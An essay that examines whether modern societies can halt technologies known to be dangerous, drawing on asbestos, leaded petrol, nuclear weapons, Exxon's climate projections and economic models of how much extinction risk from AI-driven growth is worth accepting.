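# Can modern societies stop a technology they know to be catastrophic?

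## The claim that modern societies cannot stop a dangerous technology

Since the 1950s, some scientists and writers have argued that industrial societies cannot give up a dangerous technology, even once they have recognised the danger. They reason that governments, firms and voters count on economic growth, that growth comes largely from new technology, and that whoever stops first bears the loss. Early versions of the argument concerned nuclear weapons, and later authors extended it to fossil fuels, pesticides, engineered organisms and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). If the argument is sound, better evidence of danger will change little, because these pressures, rather than a lack of evidence, keep the technology going.

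People who disagree about whether societies can stop a dangerous technology often mean different things by "stop". A *halt* is a deliberate and lasting end to the development or use of a technology. *Restraint* is any deliberate choice to slow, delay, limit or forgo one. A halt is the strongest form of restraint, while postponing a weapon by five years is restraint but not a halt. A *known danger* is one that the relevant experts and the responsible authorities both accept as real, though its size may still be uncertain. The doctors who first prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness did not know that it harmed unborn children, so their mistake is not evidence about whether a society can stop a technology it knows to be dangerous.

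### The argument

Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Modern societies need economic growth, or prize it above most other things.
2. New technology drives that growth.
3. Stopping a technology costs growth and position now, while the harm it would prevent comes later or falls on other people.
4. No institution has both the authority to impose that cost and a motive to do so.
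5. Therefore nobody will halt a technology that poses a known danger.

There is a gap between premises 2 and 3. Growth may depend on technology in general without depending on any particular technology, and a country can drop one pesticide or one class of weapon and keep getting richer. The argument works only if the dangerous technology is hard to replace or hard to separate from the useful ones around it. The word "position" in premise 3 covers some of the remaining cases, since fear of falling behind a rival leads states to keep certain weapons that add nothing to growth.

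The argument probably depends most on premise 4. A national government can usually ban a technology on its own soil but may not want to. Worried scientists and small countries in the path of the harm want to stop it but can't. The premise is also the easiest to overstate, because a single institution with both the authority and the motive would make it false in a given case.

### Where the argument comes from

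In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, offered a reason to think that if societies cannot stop technology in general, they cannot stop any one technology either. He thought that industry had run out of new territory to expand into, and that its effects now reached across the whole globe while political authority still stopped at borders. He called suppressing the worst technologies one at a time a "pseudosolution" to this problem.

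His first objection was that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. He cited military secrecy, where attempts to keep classified science separate from open science last perhaps five years. He then argued that a ban on anything with military uses would reward whoever broke it, so it would need worldwide enforcement, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts. The objection he considered most important was that prohibiting invention went against the whole ethos of the industrial age. He found it hard to imagine such a restraint succeeding.

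The evidence from secrecy seems weak, because keeping people from knowing how to do something is different from keeping them from doing it. An entire profession can know how to make a poison gas without any of its members making it. The objection about enforcement is much stronger, at least for weapons. It is weaker for a technology that mainly harms the country using it, since that country gains from a ban whatever its neighbours do.

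Von Neumann also allowed that people might accept such a prohibition if the disasters they feared had already happened and had left them completely disillusioned with technological civilisation. He added that even the recent wars had not done this, and that industry had recovered with particular vigour in the worst-hit places. He recommended instead an end to war as an instrument of policy, new political forms, and in the meantime a long run of small, correct decisions.

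He was not a reliable forecaster, and didn't claim to be. In the same essay, he wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil may already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and suggested that within a few decades energy might be free, with coal and oil used mainly as chemical raw materials. If that forecast had been right, progress would have removed the danger from fossil fuels without anyone having to stop their use.

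Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, recommended nearly the opposite in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and might require only knowledge to make, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large plants. He considered leaving the planet and building defensive shields, but rejected both. He instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

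Joy's account of the obstacles nonetheless resembles the premises above. Companies were developing these technologies for profit under global competition, and he blamed "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know". He argued that commercial use would also make it harder to verify that parties to an agreement were complying, because forbidden work would be harder to tell from legitimate work. He thought the problem had been simpler in 1945, because military and civilian nuclear technology were reasonably easy to separate and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test.

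But Joy did not think it was too late, and he cited the United States' unilateral and unconditional abandonment of biological weapons development as a precedent. A reply published the following month, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had considered the issues deeply. His essay is also limited as evidence because most of what he feared was a forecast, not a known danger. He thought a breakthrough in molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years. More than twenty-five years later, nobody has built one. An authority's decision not to act on that warning therefore doesn't show that it was unable to stop a technology it knew to be dangerous.

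Ronald Wright, a historian and novelist, extends the argument to prehistory and the ancient world. Wright (2019), in *Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?*, restates the thesis of his 2004 lectures, *A Short History of Progress*. A progress trap is a chain of successes that leads to disaster once it reaches a certain scale. In an example reported by Quill and Quire, a Canadian book magazine, hunters who learned to kill two mammoths instead of one had made progress, but those who learned to drive 200 over a cliff had plenty to eat only for a while. Wright also cites Sumerian irrigation, which fed one of the first civilisations but built up salt in its fields.

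Much of this concerns dangers nobody knew about, and Wright himself writes that people seldom see them before it is too late. A passage in his 2004 book, reproduced in Queen's University's course reading *Biogeochemistry and Global Change* (2008), is closer to the present question. A village on good farmland is a good idea, but a city that paves over the farmland is a bad one, and by then no one can easily move the city. The problem might have been easy to prevent but may be impossible to fix. Meanwhile, the people at the top have a stake in things as they are, and they go on prospering long after everyone else has begun to suffer. This gives premise 4 a mechanism, since the people with the authority to stop are the last to feel a reason to.

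By 2019 Wright thought that societies could no longer plead ignorance, because science could foresee the consequences of warming and some had already arrived. He blamed "the delusion of endless growth", corporate profit-seeking and a lack of global political will. His history can't support the whole argument, though, because we can't tell from a list of societies that fell how many others saw a trap and avoided it.

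The most recent of these statements, The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024), criticizes the progress narrative, the belief that innovation and markets generally make human life better. It argues that technology gives groups power and that power wins competitions, in markets as in war, so groups that choose a low-tech future are unlikely ever to become the majority. It also argues that people put up with the harm pesticides do because many farms depend on them to stay viable. This is an example of lock-in, in which past investment, rules and habits make a technology much harder to abandon than it once was.

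The Consilience Project's opening example is leaded petrol. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, proposed the lead additive in 1921 to stop engines knocking, and the last country to ban leaded petrol did so in 2021. The Consilience Project rightly presents this as an indictment, because lead is a potent neurotoxin, especially harmful to children, and the bans took a century to complete. But governments all over the world did end the ordinary road use of a product that an entire industry had relied on. Some uses remain, including in light aircraft in the United States, and people still sell the fuel illegally in some developing countries. Governments could ban the additive and keep the car, so the example again shows that stopping one technology is different from stopping technology in general.

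### Impossible, unlikely, or too late

These authors disagree about how strong the claim is. Von Neumann comes closest to holding that a halt is impossible, but he allows an exception. Joy and Wright seem to think that a halt could still happen, but fear that it will come too late. The Consilience Project expects disaster on the present course and proposes to avoid it by making developers identify and deal with side effects in advance. It helps to separate three versions of the claim, because different evidence counts against each.

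One clear counterexample would refute the claim that stopping is impossible. It would have to be a lasting halt to a technology that was known to be dangerous and was worth something, in money or military strength, to the people who gave it up. Someone could dismiss any such case by deciding afterward that the technology can't have been very valuable, or people would have kept it. To prevent this, its value has to be judged by what governments and firms believed and spent before the decision.

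The claim that stopping is unlikely under present institutions is about frequency, so a single counterexample does little damage to it. A high rate of halts among technologies that were both dangerous and wanted, including some that were hard to give up, would count against it. Nobody has a clean list of such cases. Failures are easier to find than successes because histories cover the weapons that armies deployed, while the records of cancelled ones tend to stay in archives. Counting only the famous cases therefore makes restraint look rarer than it was. On the other hand, some projects were cancelled because they did not work, and counting those as restraint makes it look more common than it was. The claim also covers only present institutions, so a new treaty body or regulator could make it out of date without showing that it had been wrong.

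*Stopping is possible but usually comes too late.* The evidence that matters for this version of the claim is when halts happened. Halts that authorities imposed because of a forecast, before serious harm, would count against it, and halts that cluster after disasters would support it. Leaded petrol fits it well. How much lateness matters depends on the danger. People can still ban lead after a century of lead poisoning, but no one can act after an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human prospects. For dangers of that kind, "usually too late" is in practice hardly better than "impossible". Joy made a similar point when he warned that doing the right thing only at last may mean losing the chance to do it.

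### The five steps of a halt

Asking whether a society "can stop" runs several questions together. A halt needs all of the following:

1. Experts and authorities accept the danger.
2. They judge that stopping is worth its cost.
3. Someone with the authority to stop it decides to.
4. Rivals stop too.
5. The stop lasts.

In Joy's account, the American atomic bomb programme began out of fear that Hitler would get the weapon first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists thought the effort should perhaps end. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, argued for continuing, and it continued. One government controlled the project and no rival was then close to a bomb, so the government could have stopped it, but the people in charge did not judge that stopping was worth it. Joy suspects the work continued simply because it had momentum, with the first test almost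 ready.

A year later, the obstacle was instead that no authority above the United States and the Soviet Union could decide for both. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger plain, and Oppenheimer had helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that nations hand over their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. So at least some people with influence in Washington had taken the first two steps. The report led to the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946, but the United Nations never adopted it. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes's view that the plan's sanctions doomed it, and that Stalin's government would almost certainly have refused anyway. The final step, making a halt last, never came up, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949.

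The American decision on biological weapons went differently because the fourth step mattered less. As Joy explains it, the weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but hostile states or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it did not develop them first, whether or not anyone else stopped. An international convention followed in 1972, but that alone does not prove that rivals had stopped, because a government can sign a treaty and break it in secret.

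It is tempting to put a probability on each step and multiply. Five steps at 50% each give about 3%, which makes a halt look close to hopeless. But that calculation is valid only if the steps are independent, and they aren't. The correct formula is

P(halt) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

where the bar means "given that" the steps after it have already happened. Each of these conditional probabilities may be far from the figure one would give for the step on its own.

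The steps to stopping a technology tend to succeed or fail together, mainly because a visible disaster can make all of them more likely at once. It settles arguments about whether the danger is real, makes the losses from stopping look small, gives politicians a reason to act, frightens rival governments, and leaves a memory that helps keep the ban in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a disaster has a 30% chance of happening, and that each of the five steps has a 90% chance of success if it does and a 33% chance if it doesn't. Each step then has an average chance of about 50%. But the chance of completing all five is about 18%, nearly six times the 3% that comes from treating the steps as independent. Almost all of that 18% comes from the case where the disaster happens.

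Dependence between the steps can also lower the odds. Officials who expect their rivals to carry on will judge that stopping is not worthwhile, so doubt about the fourth step makes the second less likely. Proof that a weapon is dangerous is also proof that it is useful. The bombing of Hiroshima convinced the physicists that no one should ever drop another bomb, but it also showed every government that the bomb worked. In such a case, success at the first step makes the fourth less likely, and multiplying the separate odds would give too high a figure.

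## How a danger comes to be accepted as known

A danger is usually accepted in stages. Someone reports harm, or a reason to expect it, and specialists argue about the report until most of them agree. A government then accepts the finding, for example by regulating the product or compensating the people it has injured, and later the law may require someone to act. A delay counts as a failure to stop a known danger only if it comes after acceptance, since an earlier delay shows only that the country was slow to learn.

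The 14 case histories in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) make it possible to date these stages. The agency, an EU body, added 20 more in a second volume in 2013. For the first volume, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators did or failed to do, what harm or expense resulted, and what others could learn from it. Most of the histories concern authorities who acted too late, because the agency wanted to study such cases. They are useful for studying how acceptance stalls, but not for estimating how often it does.

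### Asbestos

Asbestos mining began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from the mineral. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the first warning to 1898. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that doctors had traced lung injuries to asbestos work, and that the dust looked sharp and jagged under a microscope, like glass. Two similar reports by women inspectors followed in 1909 and 1910. Politicians and policy-makers received them, but nobody acted on them, even though they were never refuted.

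In 1906, a government inquiry into compensation for industrial disease missed another chance. Montague Murray, a London doctor, described a patient who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The patient had told him that the nine other people in his first workroom had all died at about thirty. But Murray added that factories now took considerable trouble over the dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. The inquiry left asbestos off its list. No one checked the patient's story or examined the surviving workers at his factory, although Deane had already suggested what kind of mortality statistics would help. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They could decide this without settling what caused the disease, because they only had to judge whether a policy was likely to lose money.

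The British government accepted the danger of asbestos in 1930 and 1931. Two of its inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them, and in 66% of those who had done the work for twenty years or more. They probably undercounted, since people too ill to work had left. The government responded with the world's first asbestos regulations, but these covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules did not protect the people who fitted asbestos insulation, whose risk turned out to be even higher.

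The link between asbestos and cancer was harder to establish because cancer takes so long to appear. Lung cancer typically followed first exposure by 20 to 25 years, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, by about 40. By the time researchers had counted the deaths from one level of dust, factories had lowered it, and their owners could say that the new level was safe. No one could prove otherwise for another generation. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna", and Murray's reassurance in 1906 was an early example. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers still pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party, a group that excluded colleagues who had died.

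Even so, by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, apparently after as little as a few months' exposure. Britain did not ban all forms of it until 1999. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace is a campaign group, but the study chose a cautious starting date, since it counted the delay only from after experts had agreed on mesothelioma. Some delay was defensible because asbestos also prevented fires and made brakes more reliable. But substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, so this defence largely no longer applied in the two decades before Britain's ban.

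### Leaded petrol

Most of the delay in stopping leaded petrol came before officials accepted that it was dangerous. People had recognised since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system, and workers died making the petrol additive in 1924. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe a "one day trial" of leaded petrol in the United States in 1925, at which many experts warned of the likely effects on health. Companies then sold it across the country and later the world.

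Robert Kehoe became the lead industry's designated spokesman, and his chief opponent was the geochemist Clair Patterson. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) uses the two men to explain why it took two years to put lead into petrol and sixty to remove it. The magazine The Nation estimated that about 68 million young children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987, though the estimate came from a journalist rather than an epidemiologist.

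The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepted the health case against leaded petrol in the 1970s, when it also had an engineering reason to remove the lead. Catalytic converters clean exhaust gases with platinum, and lead ruins the platinum. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the EPA feared that someone might invent a converter that needed no platinum, so it ordered a phased reduction on health grounds as well. The industry fought the order in the courts and lost. By 1986 leaded petrol had almost disappeared from the American market. Japan had regulated the additive earlier than the United States.

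| | Asbestos, Britain | Leaded petrol, United States |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1898 | 1925 |
| Official acceptance | 1931 | 1970s |
| Effective ban | 1999 | about 1986 |
| Years from warning to acceptance | 33 | about 50 |
| Years from acceptance to ban | 68 | 10 to 15 |

Asbestos is much better evidence than American leaded petrol that a society may fail to stop a known danger. The United States phased out leaded petrol fairly quickly once the EPA accepted the health case, probably because cars with catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel anyway.

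The dates don't clearly separate slowness to recognize a danger from unwillingness to stop, because people who expect to lose if a danger is accepted have a reason to prevent its acceptance. Officials can also have a reason to resist it. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite Ozonoff and Boden's explanation that an agency acknowledging a hazard invites demands to act, complaints that it should have acted sooner, and a fight with the affected industry. Some of the fifty years that American officials took to accept the danger of lead may therefore reflect unwillingness to stop rather than slow learning.

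### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave a general reason why societies tend to act too late, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't easily predict its effects. The effects become clear only after wide use, and by then so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

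Asbestos and leaded petrol fit the dilemma only in part. Both became harder to give up as their use spread, but somebody pointed out the danger of each while the technology was still young. Nobody knew in 1898 or 1925 how large the harm would be, though some of that ignorance was avoidable. Gee and Greenberg argue that the British and French authorities could have surveyed workers' health and dust exposure over the long term after the first warnings. Mesothelioma fits the dilemma better, since a survey in 1906 would probably have missed a disease that takes forty years to appear.

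Collingridge recommended introducing technologies in small steps and keeping them flexible, so that people could find mistakes quickly and correct them at low cost. This seems sensible for most products, but it works only if mistakes show up soon and people survive them, and the harm from asbestos did not show up soon.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Sometimes specialists largely agree, and a company with money at stake tries to persuade everyone else that they don't. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared what scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, expected with what the company told the public. Of the 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers reviewed, 12, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained usable forecasts of global temperature, with 16 projections in total. The company's scientists had built or run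 the models for 12 of the projections, usually with outside collaborators, and had taken the other four from other researchers.

Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures observed from its publication up to 2019, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They first looked at warming per decade. But a good climate model can fail that test if its users guessed wrong about future emissions, so they also calculated how much warming each projection implied for a given amount of extra heating:

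implied transient climate response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in the heating effect of human activity, and F₂ₓ is the heating effect of doubling carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. A projection passed either test if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

Ten of the 16 projections passed the test on warming per decade, and 12 passed after the adjustment for heating. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, while academic and government models published between 1970 and 2007 averaged 0.19°C. Wide error bars make such a test easier to pass, but the company's scientists reported about as much uncertainty as academics did. The earliest projection, from 1977, predicted far too much warming and was less accurate than a forecast of no warming. Company reports from 1979 to 1985 also predicted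 that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the UN's climate panel declared that it had detected a human effect.

In public, Exxon emphasised doubt, as an internal memo had recommended in 1988. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. In 2015, he said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's own scientists had projected in 1982 that the difference would be about 1.3°C of warming.

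Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for divestment. That is a reason to check their work, which others can do because the documents are public and the statistical methods are established. The larger limitation is that we cannot tell from the comparison how much delay the company caused. Its scientists knew about as much as academic and government scientists did, and five of the 12 documents were published papers. Governments could have learned the same things elsewhere, and their economies' dependence on fossil fuels would probably have slowed their response anyway.

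Scientific caution also gives some help to companies that want delay. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames vested interests for resisting early action, but it also blames scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

### When the warning is wrong

Scientists and regulators have good reason to be cautious about warnings, because warnings can be wrong. Critics of early regulation worry that governments will ban useful products over risks that turn out not to exist. While preparing the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency's editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of this, but no suitable ones emerged. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner carried out a proper search.

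Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "false alarms" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had described as an overreaction. Most of the cases came from a few works by critics. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

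Only four cases qualified. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it feared a crop disease, in 1976 it set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and in 1977 it required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin. The fourth case was its slowness to allow the irradiation of food. Hansen and Tickner classified 28 of the other cases as real risks, including acid rain and radon in houses, and 32 as unsettled. In another 11, no regulator had acted. In the last 13, critics had considered only part of the risk, or reducing one risk could create another.

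Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their sample doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Because it is a list of complaints about regulation, it omits false alarms that nobody wrote about and warnings that proved right without controversy, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the list. The definition also excludes false warnings that did damage without leading to regulation. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Large studies found no link, but the scare does not count as a false alarm because no government had restricted the vaccine.

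Still, the review counts against the view that needless regulation is common. People who hold that view had every reason to list their best examples, and nearly a third of them were real hazards.

In the swine flu case, the US government acted before the feared disaster had happened. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. Forty million people were vaccinated, but no pandemic came. The government suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated.

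Hansen and Tickner think the decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, and a rough calculation supports them. Acting pays on average when the probability of the disaster, p, is greater than the cost of acting, C, divided by the loss that acting would prevent, L. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, then

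p > C / L = 135 million / 1,950 million ≈ 7%

A 7% chance of a pandemic would have justified the programme, leaving aside side effects and the lawsuits that followed. One government adviser suggested the cheaper option of making the vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer, but others thought that distributing it would then take too long.

### A catastrophe that has never happened

Asbestos eventually made enough people sick to settle most of the argument over whether it was dangerous. An existential catastrophe would also settle the argument, but too late for anyone to act on the evidence. The absence of one so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The *hazard rate* is the probability per year that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If it stays constant at h, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − h)ⁿ. With a hazard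 rate of 1%, the chance of getting through 80 years is about 45%.

Nuclear weapons have existed for roughly eighty years without an all-out nuclear war. That outcome was certain if the risk of such a war was zero, and had a 45% chance if the risk was 1% a year. So the record favours zero risk over a 1% annual risk by only a little more than two to one.

People can also test a warning about an unprecedented catastrophe by looking for smaller events that it implies will come first. Climate scientists forecast warming before anyone could distinguish it from natural variation, and Exxon's scientists predicted roughly when that would become possible. The forecast gained support once the warming was detected, whereas Joy's warning lost support when the molecular assemblers he expected within twenty years failed to appear. Testing is hardest for dangers that might give no such signs, such as an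 engineered disease that spreads widely the first time it escapes. Authorities then have to rely on the judgement of experts who may disagree.

International trade law allows governments to act against a danger before most scientists accept it. When Canada challenged the French ban on asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled in 2001 that governments may base health measures on respected scientific opinion that only a minority holds, and need not put a number on the risk. The ruling does not require them to act. The precautionary principle comes closer to a duty, since several versions hold that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious damage. However, the OECD's *The precautionary principle* notes that it has no universally accepted definition, and there is a separate dispute over who should have to prove what.

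A catastrophe that has never happened can reasonably be called "known" when the relevant experts and the responsible authorities accept that its probability is too high to ignore, for reasons others can examine. This is a lower standard than the one British officials applied to asbestos, and governments that adopt it will sometimes act on warnings that prove false, as Ford did. Waiting for victims avoids some of those mistakes, but it means learning of an existential danger too late to prevent it.

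## How much catastrophic risk economic growth is worth

A government can accept that a technology is dangerous and still judge, sometimes rightly, that stopping it would do more harm than good. Cars kill people every year, and hardly anyone wants governments to ban them. Failing to stop a known danger therefore counts against a society only if stopping it would have been better overall. Several economists have tried to work out how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for growth. Most of them write about AI, but the central formula is not specific to it.

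### Jones's stopping rule

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) contains the simplest calculation. Jones, an economist at Stanford University, supposes that in each year a society uses a technology, consumption per person grows at a rate g and everyone dies with probability δ. The society chooses the number of years, T, to use it. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT), and if the society survives, its consumption per person grows from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). For simplicity, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c forever.

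Let u(c) be the utility of a year of life at consumption c, meaning how good that year is for the person living it, and let being dead have a utility of zero. There are N people, and the society discounts the future at a rate ρ, so that wellbeing counts for less the later it comes. Expected welfare is then

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Now suppose the society considers using the technology for slightly longer. Consumption would grow by g × c, and each unit of that growth is worth u′(c), the utility of one more unit of consumption. Against this, there is a probability δ of losing u(c), which is everything a year of life is worth. The gain and the loss both apply to N people for ever, so N/ρ cancels out. Carrying on is worthwhile as long as

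δ × u(c) ≤ g × u′(c) × c

and the society should stop when the two sides become equal, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, so a society that starts using the technology should eventually stop.

Economists estimate the value of life partly from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each want $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they want $10 million for one expected death. Jones uses that figure for an American aged 40 with 40 years left to live, or about $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption in the United States is around $40,000 per person a year, so v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, is about 6.

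This gives a rule of thumb for a country as rich as the United States: a technology is worth a yearly extinction risk of at most g/6. One that adds a percentage point to annual growth would justify a risk of about 0.17% a year. Jones generously assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that Americans have been used to for 150 years. The highest acceptable risk is then about 1.7% a year. He tries values of 1% and 2% for δ, and says he made them up.

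At 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so the society should stop immediately. At 1%, g/δ is 10, so the society should continue until v rises to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of use at δ = 1% | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
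|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

### Why the shape of utility matters so much

When someone's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. Economists call the first case log utility, because utility rises with the logarithm of consumption. If today's consumption is 1, then under log utility v(c) = 6 + log c. v reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means consumption has grown to e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

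If γ is 2, utility is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and v(c) = 7c − 1. v(c) reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, after only four and a half years. Utility is 6 at today's consumption and approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. Someone with these preferences who could otherwise keep today's standard of living forever should therefore refuse any gamble on infinite wealth with more than a one-in-seven chance of death.

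Jones's second model compares a single, immediate extinction risk with ordinary growth of 2% a year. Because people would get richer anyway, the largest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls by half, from about 14% to about 7%. Log utility has no upper limit, so it makes any risk short of certain extinction worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it seems a better reason to distrust log utility at extreme wealth than to take the gamble. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result with different scenarios. Where nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero, a planner with realistic risk aversion would often choose not to develop AI that can do all human work. Growiec and Prettner could reverse this result only by assuming that utility has no upper limit.

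The people in Jones's model care only about consumption and staying alive, yet they stop the technology at once when the risk is 2% a year. So even if modern societies value growth above most other things, as the argument that they cannot stop assumes, that is not enough to explain why one would continue towards extinction. The explanation would have to be what people believe about the risk, or who decides.

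According to the same formula, poorer people should accept more risk. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5. For that person, the 10% growth is worth a 2% yearly risk, which the average American should refuse. A poorer country could therefore have good reason to continue after a richer one had stopped, even if they agreed about the danger and the benefits.

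### Longer lives and later generations

Jones found that much larger risks are justified if a technology that speeds up growth also lengthens lives, which it might do by curing diseases. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so they can outweigh a risk of death that no amount of wealth could. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest single extinction risk worth taking then changes as follows.

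| What the technology brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

These figures depend on how much later generations count. When Jones lowers the discount rate without including the medical benefits, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, because extinction would destroy more of what the society cares about. With the medical benefits, it rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would enjoy the longer lives, and their extra years now count almost in full.

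Part of that increase comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same while people live longer, which makes the population grow faster for ever. But even without that assumption, Jones finds that a high risk could be worth accepting. If a fixed number of people are born each year and their lifespans double, the population eventually doubles too. Someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that. The weak point is the assumption that only this gamble can lengthen lives. If ordinary medicine could achieve the same gains a century later, the gamble would only bring them forward, and a society that cared about the distant future would have little reason to take it.

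The value of the distant future matters just as much in biotechnology. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether faster science is still desirable if it will soon let more people engineer deadly viruses. Leaving out the possibility that civilisation ends, he found that the historical benefits of science outweigh the harm unless new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year. That would be 12 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion, much more than the best forecasts he could find.

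Those forecasts came from a tournament in which 170 people, many of whom spent dozens of hours on it, debated the risks. Half were specialists and half "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events over short periods. The specialists' forecasts implied a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of Clancy's model, someone who trusts the specialists should not want science to speed up if they think the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. They would need to value the future far more highly to reach the same conclusion from the superforecasters' estimates. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the two groups' disagreement is much larger than any that economists are likely to settle by measuring γ.

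### When standing still is dangerous

A society in Jones's model has no risk of extinction if it stops using the technology, but actual societies already face risk from nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that once any such technology exists, further progress can lower the total risk, and that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

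Their starting point is the hazard rate, the yearly probability of catastrophe. If it is δ(t) at time t, the chance that civilisation never destroys itself is

S = exp(−∫ δ(t) dt)

where the integral adds up the hazard over all future time. If the total is finite, civilisation has some chance of lasting. If the hazard stays constant, the total grows without limit, however small the hazard is. At 0.1% a year, civilisation has a 90% chance of getting through a century and a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years, but almost none of getting through ten thousand. A society that stopped all progress for ever, while still able to destroy itself, would eventually do so.

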